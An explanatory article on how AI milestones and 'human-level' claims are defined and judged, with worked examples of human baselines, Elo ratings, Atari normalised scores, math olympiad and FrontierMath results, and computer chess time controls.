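# How forecasters define human-level performance and when an AI milestone counts as reached

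## What a claim of human-level performance leaves unsaid

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) often name a year by which machines will do some task at human level. Machines overtook people at chess long ago, but a careful person could defend 1994, 1997 or 2006 as the year they reached human level. The dates differ, even though the game results are undisputed, because "human level" doesn't specify which human, what time limit, which machine, or whether a single win is enough.

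Forecasts have the same gap. Two people who both say "AI will play at human level by 2030" may be predicting different events, and in 2030 one may accept a result as human-level play that the other rejects. A *milestone* is a stated AI achievement. People forecast when it will be reached and later judge whether and when it was. The written rules for judging this are the milestone's *resolution criteria*, and most of the difficulty is in writing them before the answer is known.

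Most milestones compare a machine with people, so they need a *human baseline*, which is the measured performance of particular people under particular conditions. Often the people and the machine both take a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, would give people the same tasks, instructions, answer format and tools as the machine. It would sample adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. A sample of doctoral students would produce a different baseline from the same questions, which is why *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes "human-level" claims as dependent on both the benchmark and the sample. It adds that AI researchers tend to use whoever is easy to get, such as graduate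 students, collaborators or crowd workers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology, says developers should state how many people took the human test, how uncertain their score is, and how the conditions differed from the machine's.

Games have a ready-made scale. An *Elo rating*, after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo, is a number for playing strength that officials compute from game results. The gap between two ratings implies an expected score:

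$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Here $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the ratings of players A and B, and $E_A$ is the average number of points A should score per game, with 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. If A is rated 2500 and B is rated 2300, the exponent is −0.5, the power of ten is about 0.32, and A's expected score is 1/1.32, or about 0.76. Over 100 games A should score about 76 points, but the formula doesn't determine how many come from wins and how many from draws.

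Elo ratings have meaning only within the pool of players whose games produced them, so a rating that a machine earned against other machines is not automatically comparable with human ratings. Human players' ratings also span a wide range. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, puts a beginner at about 800, an average player at 1500 and the highest human rating on record at 2882. Taken literally, Elo's formula gives the beginner about six points in a million games against the record holder, though the true figure is probably higher, since weaker players do better in practice than the formula predicts.

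### Done, feasible, affordable

Even when people agree on which human to compare a machine with, they confuse three claims: that the machine has done the task, that a well-funded laboratory could make a machine do it, and that a machine does it at a price someone would pay.

A task can be judged feasible for a machine even if no machine ever does it. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and told them to call a task feasible if a lab with top-tier resources would need less than a year to get a machine to do it, whether or not any lab would want to try. Asking about feasibility is sensible because labs leave many things undone for lack of interest, but the answers are harder to check than a record of what machines have done.

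Patrick Levermore (2023) found the same definition awkward to apply when he scored forecasts from a 2016 survey that had used it. Because he could see only what labs had made public, he treated a task as feasible on a given date if some lab had achieved and disclosed it within a year after that date. He counted 10 of 32 milestones as met by February 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15, which is wide for events already in the past. He thought his count was probably too low, because a task can be feasible without any lab having done it, and labs may keep results private. He marked winning at the video game Angry Birds as unmet, though the median expert had given it a 90% chance within six years. The public record alone doesn't show whether the game was too hard for a rich lab or not worth a year of its time.

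A claim of human-level performance can also leave out what the AI costs to run. AI Impacts' *Human-Level AI* (2014) describes an AI that reproduces human behaviour for ten billion dollars a year. It meets one common definition of human-level, which is doing what a human does at any cost and speed, but not another, which requires that an employer could use it in place of a person. In *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, Grace (2015) warned that people often imagine the expensive and affordable versions arriving together because they have not distinguished them, when the expensive one could plausibly come years earlier. Forecasters interested in wages or economic growth should look for the machine that costs no more than a worker, but the ten-billion-dollar version already matters to those interested in how governments would react to the first such machine or what harm it could do.

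For any one task, the three dates come in a fixed order, though they can coincide. The task becomes feasible, then a machine does it, and then a machine does it cheaply. The gaps may be a few weeks or many years. A definition can also combine these claims. For example, the survey defines high-level machine intelligence as machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone deploys them.

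### The parts of a complete statement

A milestone statement must specify eight things for a stranger to be able to judge it: the task, the human, the time, the computing power, the speed and inputs, the spending, the reliability and the judge. The International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students, illustrates each one well because its rules for people are strict and its AI results have been prominent. After the 2025 contest, the mathematician Terence Tao, a former gold medallist, objected to treating AI capability as a single quantity. In his view, it varies by several orders of magnitude with the resources and assistance a system receives and with how people report the results.

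In July 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced that their AI systems had each scored 42 out of 42 on that year's Olympiad, as reported in The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). The task is clear enough, with six problems that each require a full proof, but it is less clear which humans the systems should be compared with. Only seven of the 666 contestants had a perfect score, but 29 points were enough for a gold medal, and all the contestants were already among the strongest young mathematicians in their countries. "Human level" could mean the level of a perfect scorer, a gold medalist, a contestant, or an ordinary adult, who would probably score close to zero.

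A claim may also omit the *time control*, the rule for how long a player or test-taker may think, per move or in total. Olympiad contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. The companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to submit by a deadline. Two years earlier, Google had reached a silver-medal score by solving four of the six problems, but it took two to three days. Whether that was a silver-medal performance depends on whether the milestone includes the students' time limit.

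A machine that can do more calculation per second gains more from extra time, so the time control is incomplete without a *compute budget*, the amount of calculation, or its cost, that a system may use on a task. In 2025, when OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-level Olympiad scores, the contest's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the organisers could not validate how much computing the models had used or whether people had been involved. The 2026 results came with a ban on human intervention. But according to *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026), a report in the Arabic-language newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, the two companies it covered had not published enough detail for outsiders to compare their computing resources or number of attempts. These gaps don't cast doubt on the solutions, but they limit what anyone can say about how the machines' effort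 compared with a student's nine hours.

Spending is a broader measure than computing power. It can include hardware, staff and failed attempts, and a dollar limit lets a judge compare the machine's cost with a person's wage.

*Speed normalisation* means adjusting a comparison so that faster hardware, reactions or actions alone do not decide it. This hardly matters on a written exam, but it can matter more than anything else in a fast video game, where a program may click faster than any person. Burnell and colleagues treat response speed as only partly a mental ability, because it also depends on the hardware and the network. Inputs raise a similar problem, because a program may read a game's state directly while a person has to look at a screen. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, pointed out that some of the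 2025 Olympiad systems wrote their proofs in a computer-checkable language, and that people had to put the questions into a form these systems could handle.

Riehl also objected to best-of-n, in which a model generates many solutions, grades them itself and submits the strongest. She compared it to several students working alone and handing in only their best answer. The objection is about reliability, meaning how often the system must succeed and how many tries count as one. Getting a perfect score once is a different milestone from getting one nine years out of ten, even with the same problems and time limit.

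Finally, a claim may not say who graded the answers. The Olympiad's organisers graded the Huawei and Xiaohongshu solutions. An investor, Deedy Das, reported perfect scores for four more models, but from a private test marked by AI agents, according to Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026), a Romanian news report. All six models may well deserve their 42 points, but a rule that requires official grading would count only the first two.

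### One statement, two verdicts

The statement "AI plays game G at human level" is vague. Suppose G is an invented board game with an Elo scale, and someone builds a program to play it. On a rented computing cluster with a two-hour time limit, the program plays at a rating of 2500 and each game costs $300. On an ordinary desktop computer with a five-minute limit, it plays at 2100 and each game costs a few cents. A typical professional is rated 2300 at either speed. If "human level" means the level of a typical professional, the statement is true of the program on the cluster but false of the same program on the desktop.

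| Part | First completion | Second completion |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Play G under tournament rules | The same |
| Human | Typical professionals, rating 2300 | The same |
| Time | Two hours per player | Five minutes per player |
| Computing power | Any hardware | One desktop computer |
| Speed and inputs | Program receives each position as data; an assistant moves the pieces | The same |
| Spending | No limit | At most $1 per game |
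| Reliability | At least 50 points from 100 games | The same |
| Judge | The game's federation, from the game records | The same |

Under the first completion, the program has a 200-point rating advantage, should score about 76 out of 100, and has reached human level. Under the second, it is 200 points behind, should score about 24, and has not reached human level. Luck will almost never account for a 26-point difference from an even score over 100 games, so the two completions give firm but opposite verdicts on the same program against the same people.

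Both completions are reasonable. Someone asking whether machines can match professionals at all would choose something like the first, and a player who wants a strong practice partner at home would choose the second. The two can give the same verdict if the human opponents change. The program passes under both against club players rated 1600, with about 99 and 95 points, and fails under both against champions rated 2700, with about 24 and 3.

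### Whether to be strict

There is a decent case for leaving "human level" loosely defined. People who ask about it usually care about jobs, scientific progress or danger, and a strict rule may be met too late to track these. AI Impacts gives the example of waiters. If a few customers insist on human ones, machines have not replaced people in every useful skill, but the exception would make little difference. Skills also develop at different rates, so a machine that finally matches people at everything will be far better than them at most things, and many of the consequences people had in mind may have arrived by then. A strict rule can also be met too early. *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a book of prose and poems by a computer program called Racter, was mostly a curiosity, but its publication in 1984 met the literal terms of "a machine writes a published book".

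The case for a strict definition is that someone other than the forecaster can judge the result. A loose definition lets optimists count a stunt as reaching the milestone and lets sceptics demand more after each success, without either admitting that they changed their minds. Loose definitions also make it nearly impossible to build a track record. Levermore, who had to guess 32 times whether something was feasible, remarked that forecasts would be easier to assess if the questions were about what has happened.

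The strict side has the better argument wherever a claim includes a year, since a dated forecast is of little use if nobody can recognise the event. The loose idea still helps the forecaster decide which strict statements are worth writing. Someone worried about employment might write several, with different humans for comparison and different spending limits, and put a date on each. If the dates fall close together, a single date for "human level" would have done no harm, but if they are fifteen years apart, it would have hidden most of what the forecaster believed.

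## Choosing the human and the score to beat

A milestone can compare the machine with a novice, a typical person, a professional, a record holder or a team. In some fields, machines have taken decades to get from one of these levels to another. AI Impacts estimates that computers took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman chess. An early program by Alex Bernstein played at a rating of about 800 in 1957, and Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 in 2006. The highest human rating at the time was Garry Kasparov's 2851, and even Magnus Carlsen's later peak of 2882 was below Rybka's.

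Both ends of that estimate are rough. The 800 comes from a chart in a 1999 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and AI Impacts could not find a source for the chart. Another unsourced chart shows a machine above 1000 as early as about 1950, which would make the period longer. Rybka's rating comes from a Swedish list of chess computers, so it isn't strictly comparable with a human rating. Still, no likely correction would shrink 49 years to five. If progress had been steady, machines would have passed an average player (1500) in the early 1970s and reached professional level (2200) around 1990. Two forecasters who agreed about the pace of progress could then have given dates more than fifteen years apart because one meant an average player and the other a professional.

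The time machines take to get from low to high human performance varies a lot by task. AI Impacts estimates that they took over 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman at both Go and English draughts. In the video game StarCraft, machines took about 20 years to go from beginner to high professional level. In ImageNet, a test of labelling photographs, they took only three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one. That time may be short partly because of the endpoints chosen, since a person with some training is far less skilled than a world champion.

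The strictest choice is the best human player. For example, *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls its agent, a program that plays an online strategy game on its own, "superhuman" because it placed first in every official ranking during its deployment and beat the two highest-rated humans. It won 189 games and lost 67 against the player whom the community considers the best ever, and won 32 and lost 18 against the other. By the Elo formula, those results correspond to leads of about 180 and 100 points. That player still won more than a quarter of the games against the agent, so "superhuman" here means better on average.

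### One tester and 49 Atari games

Most tasks have no rating list, so researchers who wanted a single scale for dozens of old Atari video games had to create one. The human they chose as the reference has influenced claims about AI for more than a decade.

*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) described DQN, a program that learned 49 Atari games from the screen image and the score. The human baseline was the average score of a professional games tester, who practised each game for about two hours and then played it around 20 times, for at most five minutes each. The sound was off for both the tester and the program, and the tester could not pause, save or reload.

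Points in one Atari game have nothing to do with points in another, so the comparison needs a common scale. The *human-normalised score* sets random play at 0% and the human baseline at 100%:

$$\text{human-normalised score} = 100\% \times \frac{A - R}{H - R}$$

Here $A$ is the program's score, $R$ is the score from pressing buttons at random, and $H$ is the human's score. In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, random play earns about 1.5 points and the usual human baseline is 30.5. A program that scores 60 therefore gets 58.5/29, or about 202%.

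Mnih and colleagues counted 75% of their one tester's score as broadly comparable with the tester's performance, and DQN passed that mark on 29 of the 49 games. They stated this openly, but a forecaster who saw only "human-level control" in the title could easily have imagined something stronger.

It is also unclear how skilled the tester was. "Professional" describes the person's job, and two hours of practice per game is not much. Later researchers have called this baseline a beginner, an average human or an expert. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) uses "expert" for scores that go back to professional testers. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still uses the tester's scores as its fixed human reference, eleven years later.

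By 2020 the baseline covered 57 games, and *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) described a DeepMind program that was the first of its kind to beat it on every one. The program passed the human on 51 games within its first 5 billion frames of training, but it needed 78 billion to pass the last one, Skiing. Skiing is hard for a learning program because the penalty for a missed gate arrives only at the end of the run. The baseline is also unusually strong in Skiing. A perfect run would score only about 108%, where the human's score counts as 100%, so beating the human was a much harder test than in games where the baseline player did poorly.

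### Scores against the world records

Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde questioned the baseline in 2019, a year before Agent57, in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* They collected human world records for 58 Atari games from Twin Galaxies, a website that tracks them. On the usual scale, where the baseline human is 100%, the median world record was about 4,400%. Rainbow, then one of the strongest programs, had a published median of about 200%, which was twice the baseline but far below the world records.

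The mean of the world records was far higher still, at about 99,300%, but roughly 85% of that comes from one game, Video Pinball. Random play scores 15,721 in that game, the baseline human 17,668 and the record holder 89,218,328. The formula divides by the gap between the baseline human and random play, which is so small here that the record comes out at about 4.6 million percent. The median is a better guide to how far above the baseline the best players are.

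Toromanoff and colleagues proposed putting the world record at 100% instead. The Breakout program that scored 60 points then drops from 202% to about 7%, because the record is 864. Rainbow's median against the records was below 3%, so on half the games it had covered less than a thirtieth of the distance from random play to the best human score. The researchers also tested an improved version that they built themselves, Rainbow-IQN. They ran both programs under three limits on how long a single game could last:

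| Longest game allowed | Rainbow: median | Rainbow: games above the record | Rainbow-IQN: median | Rainbow-IQN: games above the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.35% | 0 | 2.61% | 0 |
| 30 minutes | 2.61% | 1 | 2.81% | 1 |
| No limit | 2.83% | 3 | 3.13% | 4 |

The medians barely change, but the number of games on which Rainbow is "superhuman" rises from zero to one to three, with no change in how it was trained.

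Other test rules mattered too. In its originally published results, also from 30-minute games, Rainbow beat the record in two games and had a median of 4.20%. Toromanoff and colleagues retrained it under stricter rules. The emulator sometimes repeated the program's last action at random, so that the program couldn't memorise a winning sequence. The program also had to choose among all 18 possible actions and got no special signal when it lost a life. Under these rules, Rainbow beat the record in one game and had a median of 2.61%. The drop of 1.59 percentage points is almost as large as the 1.8-point gap between DQN and Rainbow under matching training rules.

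### Why a cap on play time distorts scores

In some Atari games, such as Atlantis, a good program never dies, so its score depends mostly on how long it is allowed to play. A 30-minute game yields about six times as many points as a five-minute one. When several programs survive until the time limit, they finish with nearly the same score, and the small differences between them are a poor measure of skill.

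A short time limit also makes the comparison with people less fair, because record holders often played for several hours. A program that has to stop after five minutes may be unable to match their scores, however well it plays.

The cap can also favour the machine. The tester's scores came from games of at most five minutes, but most of the leading programs, including Agent57, played for up to 30, according to *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (Fan, 2021). If points in a game come at a steady rate, nobody dies and random play earns almost nothing, a program exactly as good as the tester would score close to 600% by playing six times as long. The mismatch makes no difference in games that usually end within five minutes.

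Toromanoff and colleagues wanted no cap on the length of a game. In practice they stopped a game after 100 hours, or after five minutes without any points, because an emulator bug could otherwise leave it stuck forever. Fan argued instead for a 30-minute cap, partly because a program can circle endlessly in a game like Kangaroo, and partly because a good player should reach a high score quickly. The first reason has some force. Toromanoff and colleagues had seen programs settle into loops that kept earning a few points, and the five-minute rule doesn't stop those.

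Unlimited play also rewards endurance. Rainbow-IQN was still scoring after 100 hours in Atlantis, Defender and Asteroids, three of its four "superhuman" games. No human record holder can play for 100 hours without sleep. The machine's endurance is a real advantage, but someone interested in skill might not want to count it. The simplest fix is to give the person and the machine the same time limit, as Mnih and colleagues did in 2015. This isn't possible with world records, because players didn't set them under a common time limit.

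### Later agents against the records

Programs have since beaten many of the records, but fewer than half. *GDI* (Fan, Xiao and Huang, 2021) reported 22 records broken, and *Learnable Behavior Control* (Fan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) reported 24. The 2023 program, LBC, had a mean human-normalised score of about 10,000%, a hundred times the baseline, but still trailed the record holder on 33 of the 57 games.

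*Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concludes that no program has yet averaged 80% of the best human scores, with LBC at 76.67%. That conclusion depends on the averaging method, which caps each game at 200% of the human record. Without the cap, Fan put Agent57's mean at about 126% of the records in 2021, when at least 35 of the 57 records were still unbroken. The mean exceeded 100% because of very high scores in a few games.

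*Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) lists Agent57's scores on individual games after 90 billion frames. In Alien it averaged about 252,900, with a margin of error of about 31,000, just above the record of 251,916 that Toromanoff and colleagues found. In Amidar it averaged about 28,700 against a record of 104,159.

A world record is a stricter standard than it looks, because it is the single best game anyone has submitted, possibly after thousands of attempts by many people, while researchers usually report a program's average over many games. A program whose average equals the record would often beat it in individual games. The tester's baseline was also an average, so the older comparison was fairer in this respect.

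### Mean, median and worst game

Even after everyone agrees on the human, a milestone that covers many games needs a rule for combining them. Here are human-normalised scores for three invented programs on five invented games:

| | Program X | Program Y | Program Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | 3,000% | 400% | 130% |
| Game 2 | 90% | 300% | 120% |
| Game 3 | 80% | 250% | 110% |
| Game 4 | 70% | 5% | 105% |
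| Game 5 | 60% | 0% | 101% |
| **Mean** | 660% | 191% | 113% |
| **Median** | 80% | 250% | 110% |
| **Worst game** | 60% | 0% | 101% |
| **Games above the human** | 1 | 3 | 5 |

All three programs have a higher mean score than the human, and X's is by far the highest. Y has the highest median score, and X's median is below the human's. If the milestone requires beating the human on every game, only Z reaches it, though always by a small margin.

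The same thing happened with real programs in 2020. Badia and colleagues compared Agent57 with MuZero, another DeepMind program. MuZero had the higher mean (5,662% against 4,766%) and the higher median (2,382% against 1,933%). Its score of over 27,000% in Beam Rider raised its mean substantially. But it beat the human on only 51 of the 57 games, and in Venture, one of the other six, it did no better than random play.

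Badia and colleagues preferred a *capped* score, which counts anything above 100% as 100% and anything below zero as zero. On that measure Agent57 averaged 100% and MuZero about 90%. A program can average 100% only if it at least matches the human on every game, so the capped score suits a claim about general competence. Fan objected that it hides how far a program exceeds the human. This is a drawback for ranking strong programs, but it hardly matters when deciding whether a milestone was reached.

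All of these summaries are correct, but a milestone worded only as "outperforms humans on Atari" doesn't specify which one to use. People later disagreed over whether AI had met an Atari milestone in the expert survey.

### A team of mathematicians, or eight of them

A human baseline can come from teams rather than individuals. In March 2025 the research group Epoch AI held a contest in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to get a human baseline for FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. According to Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, about forty strong undergraduates and subject experts competed in eight teams of four or five. Each team had four and a half hours for 23 problems. Teams could search the internet and write code, but they could not use generative AI or ask anyone outside the team.

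The average team solved 19% of the problems, and most teams solved between 13% and 26%. OpenAI's o4-mini, which Epoch AI used for the comparison, solved about 22%, or five problems. Epoch AI considered this roughly equal to the average team's score because there were so few problems. But if a problem counts as solved when at least one of the eight teams solved it, the human score rises to about 35%, well above o4-mini's.

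Epoch AI saw problems with both figures. None of the teams had experts in all four of the contest's advanced subjects, so 19% probably understates what a well-chosen team could do. The pooled figure is based on eight human attempts at each problem, while the model had one, so 35% is probably too high. Epoch AI guessed that a fair human score on these problems was between 20% and 30%.

The choice of problems also affects the human baseline. Research-level problems made up 70% of the contest but only 40% of the full benchmark. When Epoch AI reweighted the results to match the full benchmark, the average team's score came to about 30% and the pooled teams' to 52%, so it suggested that the most informative human baseline was between 30% and 50%. But the same adjustment gave o4-mini 37%, about twice the 19% it scored on the full benchmark. The adjusted human scores may be just as far off. The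 unadjusted scores are safer to use, although they apply only to these 23 problems.

The baseline also reflected small teams working under time pressure. A team that tried every problem had less than 12 minutes for each, or roughly 50 minutes if the members split the problems up and worked individually. Survey respondents later reported spending about 40 minutes on average on their favourite problem. The model took 5 to 20 minutes per problem. Epoch AI thought it very possible that people would do much better with more time.

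The benchmark has changed since then. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out in June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 123 corrected problems and 5 removed ones in the three easier tiers, which include all the contest's levels of difficulty. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported significantly higher AI scores on the new version, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in the lead. Those scores aren't comparable with the 19% or 35% from the contest, because the human teams worked on the old problems. When a test's problems change, someone has to recheck the human answers or run a new contest to get a valid human baseline.

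### What a human baseline should report

The FrontierMath contest is unusually well documented. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that most tests of large AI models need more rigorous and transparent human baselines. They used measurement theory, the study of what test scores can establish, to write recommendations for designing, running and reporting a baseline. They turned these into a checklist and used it to review 115 existing baselines. *Position* concludes that current methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to support the "super-human" claims that people often make for models.

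Under the reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developers should report the human participants' qualifications, how they recruited them, and what resources the participants could use. If developers use a human figure other than an average, such as the best score, they should explain why. If a human comparison isn't feasible, they should say so and offer another reference point, such as expert judgement.

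The two baselines in this section do well on different checklist items. Mnih and colleagues described the tester's conditions in enough detail to repeat them, but they had only one tester, so nobody can estimate how much another professional's scores would have differed. Epoch AI had about forty people and reported the range across teams, the prizes, the tools and the mix of problems, so readers can see why the baseline might be 19% or 35%. The choice between those figures depends on the claim, so a checklist can't settle it, but it can give a judge enough information to notice when a headline has picked the more convenient one.

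### When the record holder is the wrong human

Someone who only wants to know whether a machine is competent could object to the world-record comparison. Most people who do a job well are nowhere near the best in the world at it, and employers hire them anyway. A world-record standard would place nearly every human below human level. Badia and colleagues took this side in the Agent57 paper, accepting that their human baseline might underestimate what people can do but defending it as a marker of "reasonable performance" across the games.

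Another drawback of using records as a standard is that they depend on how many people tried and for how long. The record in a popular game is probably harder to beat than an equally impressive-looking one in a game few people tried. Records also change, so if a milestone is defined as "beats the world record" without a date, it is unclear whether a later record counts. Toromanoff and colleagues took their records from the website on 25 July 2019.

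This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that human-level play requires beating the champion. It doesn't justify the word "superhuman", which was the main target of Toromanoff and colleagues. That word calls for a comparison with the best human players. A program that beats a tester with two hours' practice but loses to the best players by a factor of forty is not superhuman in the sense a chess player would use.

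The reply also doesn't show that the tester was a good choice to represent ordinary competence. The baseline was barely above random play in Video Pinball but close to perfect in Skiing, so the skill needed to beat it varies widely across the 57 games. A better baseline would be the typical score of a few dozen people who play a game regularly, under the same time limit as the machine. That would cost more than hiring one tester, but it would measure the people most readers think of when they hear "human level".

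## Setting the clock and the hardware

Giving a person and a machine the same time limit doesn't give them the same amount of thinking, because a faster machine gets through more in every minute. This is easiest to see in chess, where most strong programs have been *search programs*. They choose a move by trying the possible moves, the replies to each, the replies to those and so on, and scoring the positions they reach. Looking at more positions usually leads to a better move, and the number of positions is a simple product:

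$$\text{positions per move} = \text{positions per second} \times \text{seconds per move}$$

Doubling the speed of a chess program's processor has the same effect as doubling its thinking time. Hippke's *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) uses this to imitate a slow computer on a fast one. A desktop processor from the mid-2000s ran the program Stockfish 8 at 777,000 positions a second. With 40 moves in 15 minutes, or 22.5 seconds a move, it could examine about 17.5 million positions per move. A machine ten times as fast needs about 2.25 seconds to examine as many, so it can play at the same strength with 90 seconds for all 40 moves.

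A time limit needs a compute budget to go with it, because faster hardware can do more in the same time. At three minutes a move, Stockfish 8 would examine about 180,000 positions on a good home computer from 1989 and about 13 billion on one from 2021, based on speeds Hippke collected.

A chess program can run on faster hardware, but a grandmaster can only be given more time, and people and programs don't gain from extra time at the same rate. In May 1994, Intel held a blitz tournament in Munich, with five minutes per player per game. According to ChessBase (2021), the company that publishes the chess program Fritz, Fritz 3 tied for first place with the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a field of 17 grandmasters, and its results corresponded to a rating above 2800. Within a year it also played a grandmaster tournament in Bad Godesberg at 40 moves in two hours, on the same type of 90 MHz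 Pentium computer, and scored 5½ out of 11, which corresponded to a rating of 2452.

So Fritz did about 350 points worse against people when everyone had more time, although the extra time must have improved its own play. Five minutes for 40 moves is 7.5 seconds a move, and two hours for 40 moves is 180 seconds a move, which is 24 times as long, or about 4.6 doublings. If Fritz gained 50 points from each doubling, roughly the rate that Hippke's figures imply, it gained about 230 points in total, and its opponents must have gained nearly 600.

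That figure is very rough. Each rating comes from so few games that it could easily be off by 150 points. Some of the weaker players in Bad Godesberg had practised at home against their own copies of Fritz. Against the four grandmasters there, who mostly hadn't, Fritz performed at 2652, so part of the drop was probably due to preparation. But grandmasters at the time also expected slow games to suit them, plausibly because people overlook simple threats in a five-minute game, which a program rarely does at any speed. With more time, people catch most of these threats and can also use long-term plans, which the programs of the 1990s handled badly.

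### When computers caught up at chess

Depending on the time limit and the hardware, computers reached human level at chess anywhere from about 1990 to 2006:

| Rule | Year | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster level at blitz | About 1990 | Rexchess at least breaks even with grandmasters |
| World champion's level at blitz | 1994 | Fritz 3 ties with Kasparov in Munich |
| Beating the world champion at 25 minutes a side | 1994 | Genius knocks Kasparov out in London |
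| Beating the world champion in a match at tournament speed, on any hardware | 1997 | Deep Blue beats Kasparov 3½–2½ |
| The same, on a computer anyone can buy | 2006 | Deep Fritz beats Vladimir Kramnik 4–2 |
| A machine rating above the best human rating | 2006 | Rybka 1.2 has 2902, Kasparov 2851 |

The earliest date comes from the recollection of Larry Kaufman, who worked on Rexchess and several later programs, in a forum discussion, *what is the oldest hardware when engines at GM level?* (2020). He recalled Rexchess making an even or better score against grandmasters in a blitz tournament, on a 25 MHz computer. He put equality with grandmasters at tournament speed about five years later, in the mid-1990s, but said he couldn't be precise. His memory of the details may be off, since he also dated some faster games to 1991 or 1992 and thought they might have been played on a Pentium, which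 Intel didn't release until 1993.

Munich is better documented, but Fritz tied with Kasparov there and then lost the play-off to him. The Independent's *Chess*, a report from the time, gives the score as 4–1. According to ChessBase, Kasparov spent the half-hour break planning how to play against the program. Fritz's result would count under a rule based on tournament placings, but not under one that requires a match win.

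Three months later Kasparov lost at a slower speed. The Independent's *Champion checked by silicon genius* reported that each player had 25 minutes per game. The program, Pentium Genius 2, won the first game with eight minutes to spare and drew the second, eliminating Kasparov in the first round of the tournament. The newspaper called this the first time a machine had beaten a world champion at a relatively slow speed.

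The Spectator warned at the time against drawing large conclusions, because this was still speed chess and Kasparov had been visibly nervous at facing the computer in the first game. Genius beat another strong grandmaster in the next round, then lost both games of its semi-final to Viswanathan Anand. Hartson (1994), in *Chess ace triumphs over the machine*, described it holding on to an extra pawn in one game while neglecting its king's safety, and blundering in a level endgame in the other. Kasparov also won a two-game rematch in Cologne by 1½–½, although The Independent reported that Genius was running about 33% faster than in London. At 50 points per doubling, that extra speed was worth only about 20 points, far too little to show up in two games. The London result showed that a program on an ordinary processor could beat the champion at 25-minute chess, but not that it was the better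 player, even at that speed.

### Deep Blue's six games

Most people date computers' victory over humans at chess to May 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3½–2½. IBM describes it as the first computer to defeat a reigning world champion in a match under standard tournament time controls. Players had two hours for their first 40 moves, a speed at which people had still been beating computers. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version 4–2 in 1996, though he lost the first game.

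The usual objection is that six games are too few. AI Impacts notes that Deep Blue's win doesn't imply that it had a higher rating than Kasparov. Deep Blue won two games, lost one and drew three. If two players are exactly equal and each game has a 50% chance of being a draw, a given player will score at least 3½ out of 6 about 39% of the time. Taken literally, Deep Blue's score corresponds to a rating lead of just under 60 points, but it is also quite compatible with Deep Blue being somewhat weaker than Kasparov. Hippke placed Deep Blue at 2900 on his chart of ratings by year, a choice he called a bit arbitrary.

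Whether Deep Blue's win was lucky matters only if the milestone is about playing strength. Deep Blue clearly met the milestone "A computer beats the world champion in a match at tournament speed" in May 1997 either way. Showing that "Computers play better than the world champion" would have required many more games, and Deep Blue never played Kasparov again.

The 1997 date also depends on allowing any hardware. Deep Blue had 480 custom chess chips and could examine 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in a typical three-minute move. Hsu (1999), one of its designers, wrote in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips* that each chip searched 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. He thought a new chip design could reach about 30 million, which might be enough for a desktop computer or even a laptop to beat the champion. Programs on computers that anyone could buy drew three matches with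 leading players in 2002 and 2003, two of them against Kasparov, and beat the reigning champion, Kramnik, in 2006.

The earlier blitz results would have given a fair forecast of when programs would match the champion at tournament speed. The top rating on the Swedish list of chess computers rose from 1631 in 1984 to 2902 in 2006, or about 58 points a year. At that rate, a program that matched the champion at blitz in 1994 but was 350 points weaker at tournament speed would have needed about six more years to catch up. That gives a date of 2000, two or three years before the drawn matches.

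### Ratings from games between machines

A rating is based on far more games than any match, so luck affects it much less. The Swedish list, *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2020-12*, uses games at tournament speed, in which each player gets two hours for the first 40 moves and an hour for each further 20. It publishes a 95% confidence interval with each rating.

The Swedish association originally calibrated its machine ratings to human ones using several hundred games against Swedish players, but such games became harder to arrange as programs improved. It has since shifted the whole scale several times. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, it subtracted 70 points in 1989 and another 100 in 2000 because the top programs' ratings were too high compared with people's. At 58 points a year, 100 points equal nearly two years of rating gains. Without the second correction, a machine would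 have passed the best human rating around 2004, even if everyone had played exactly the same.

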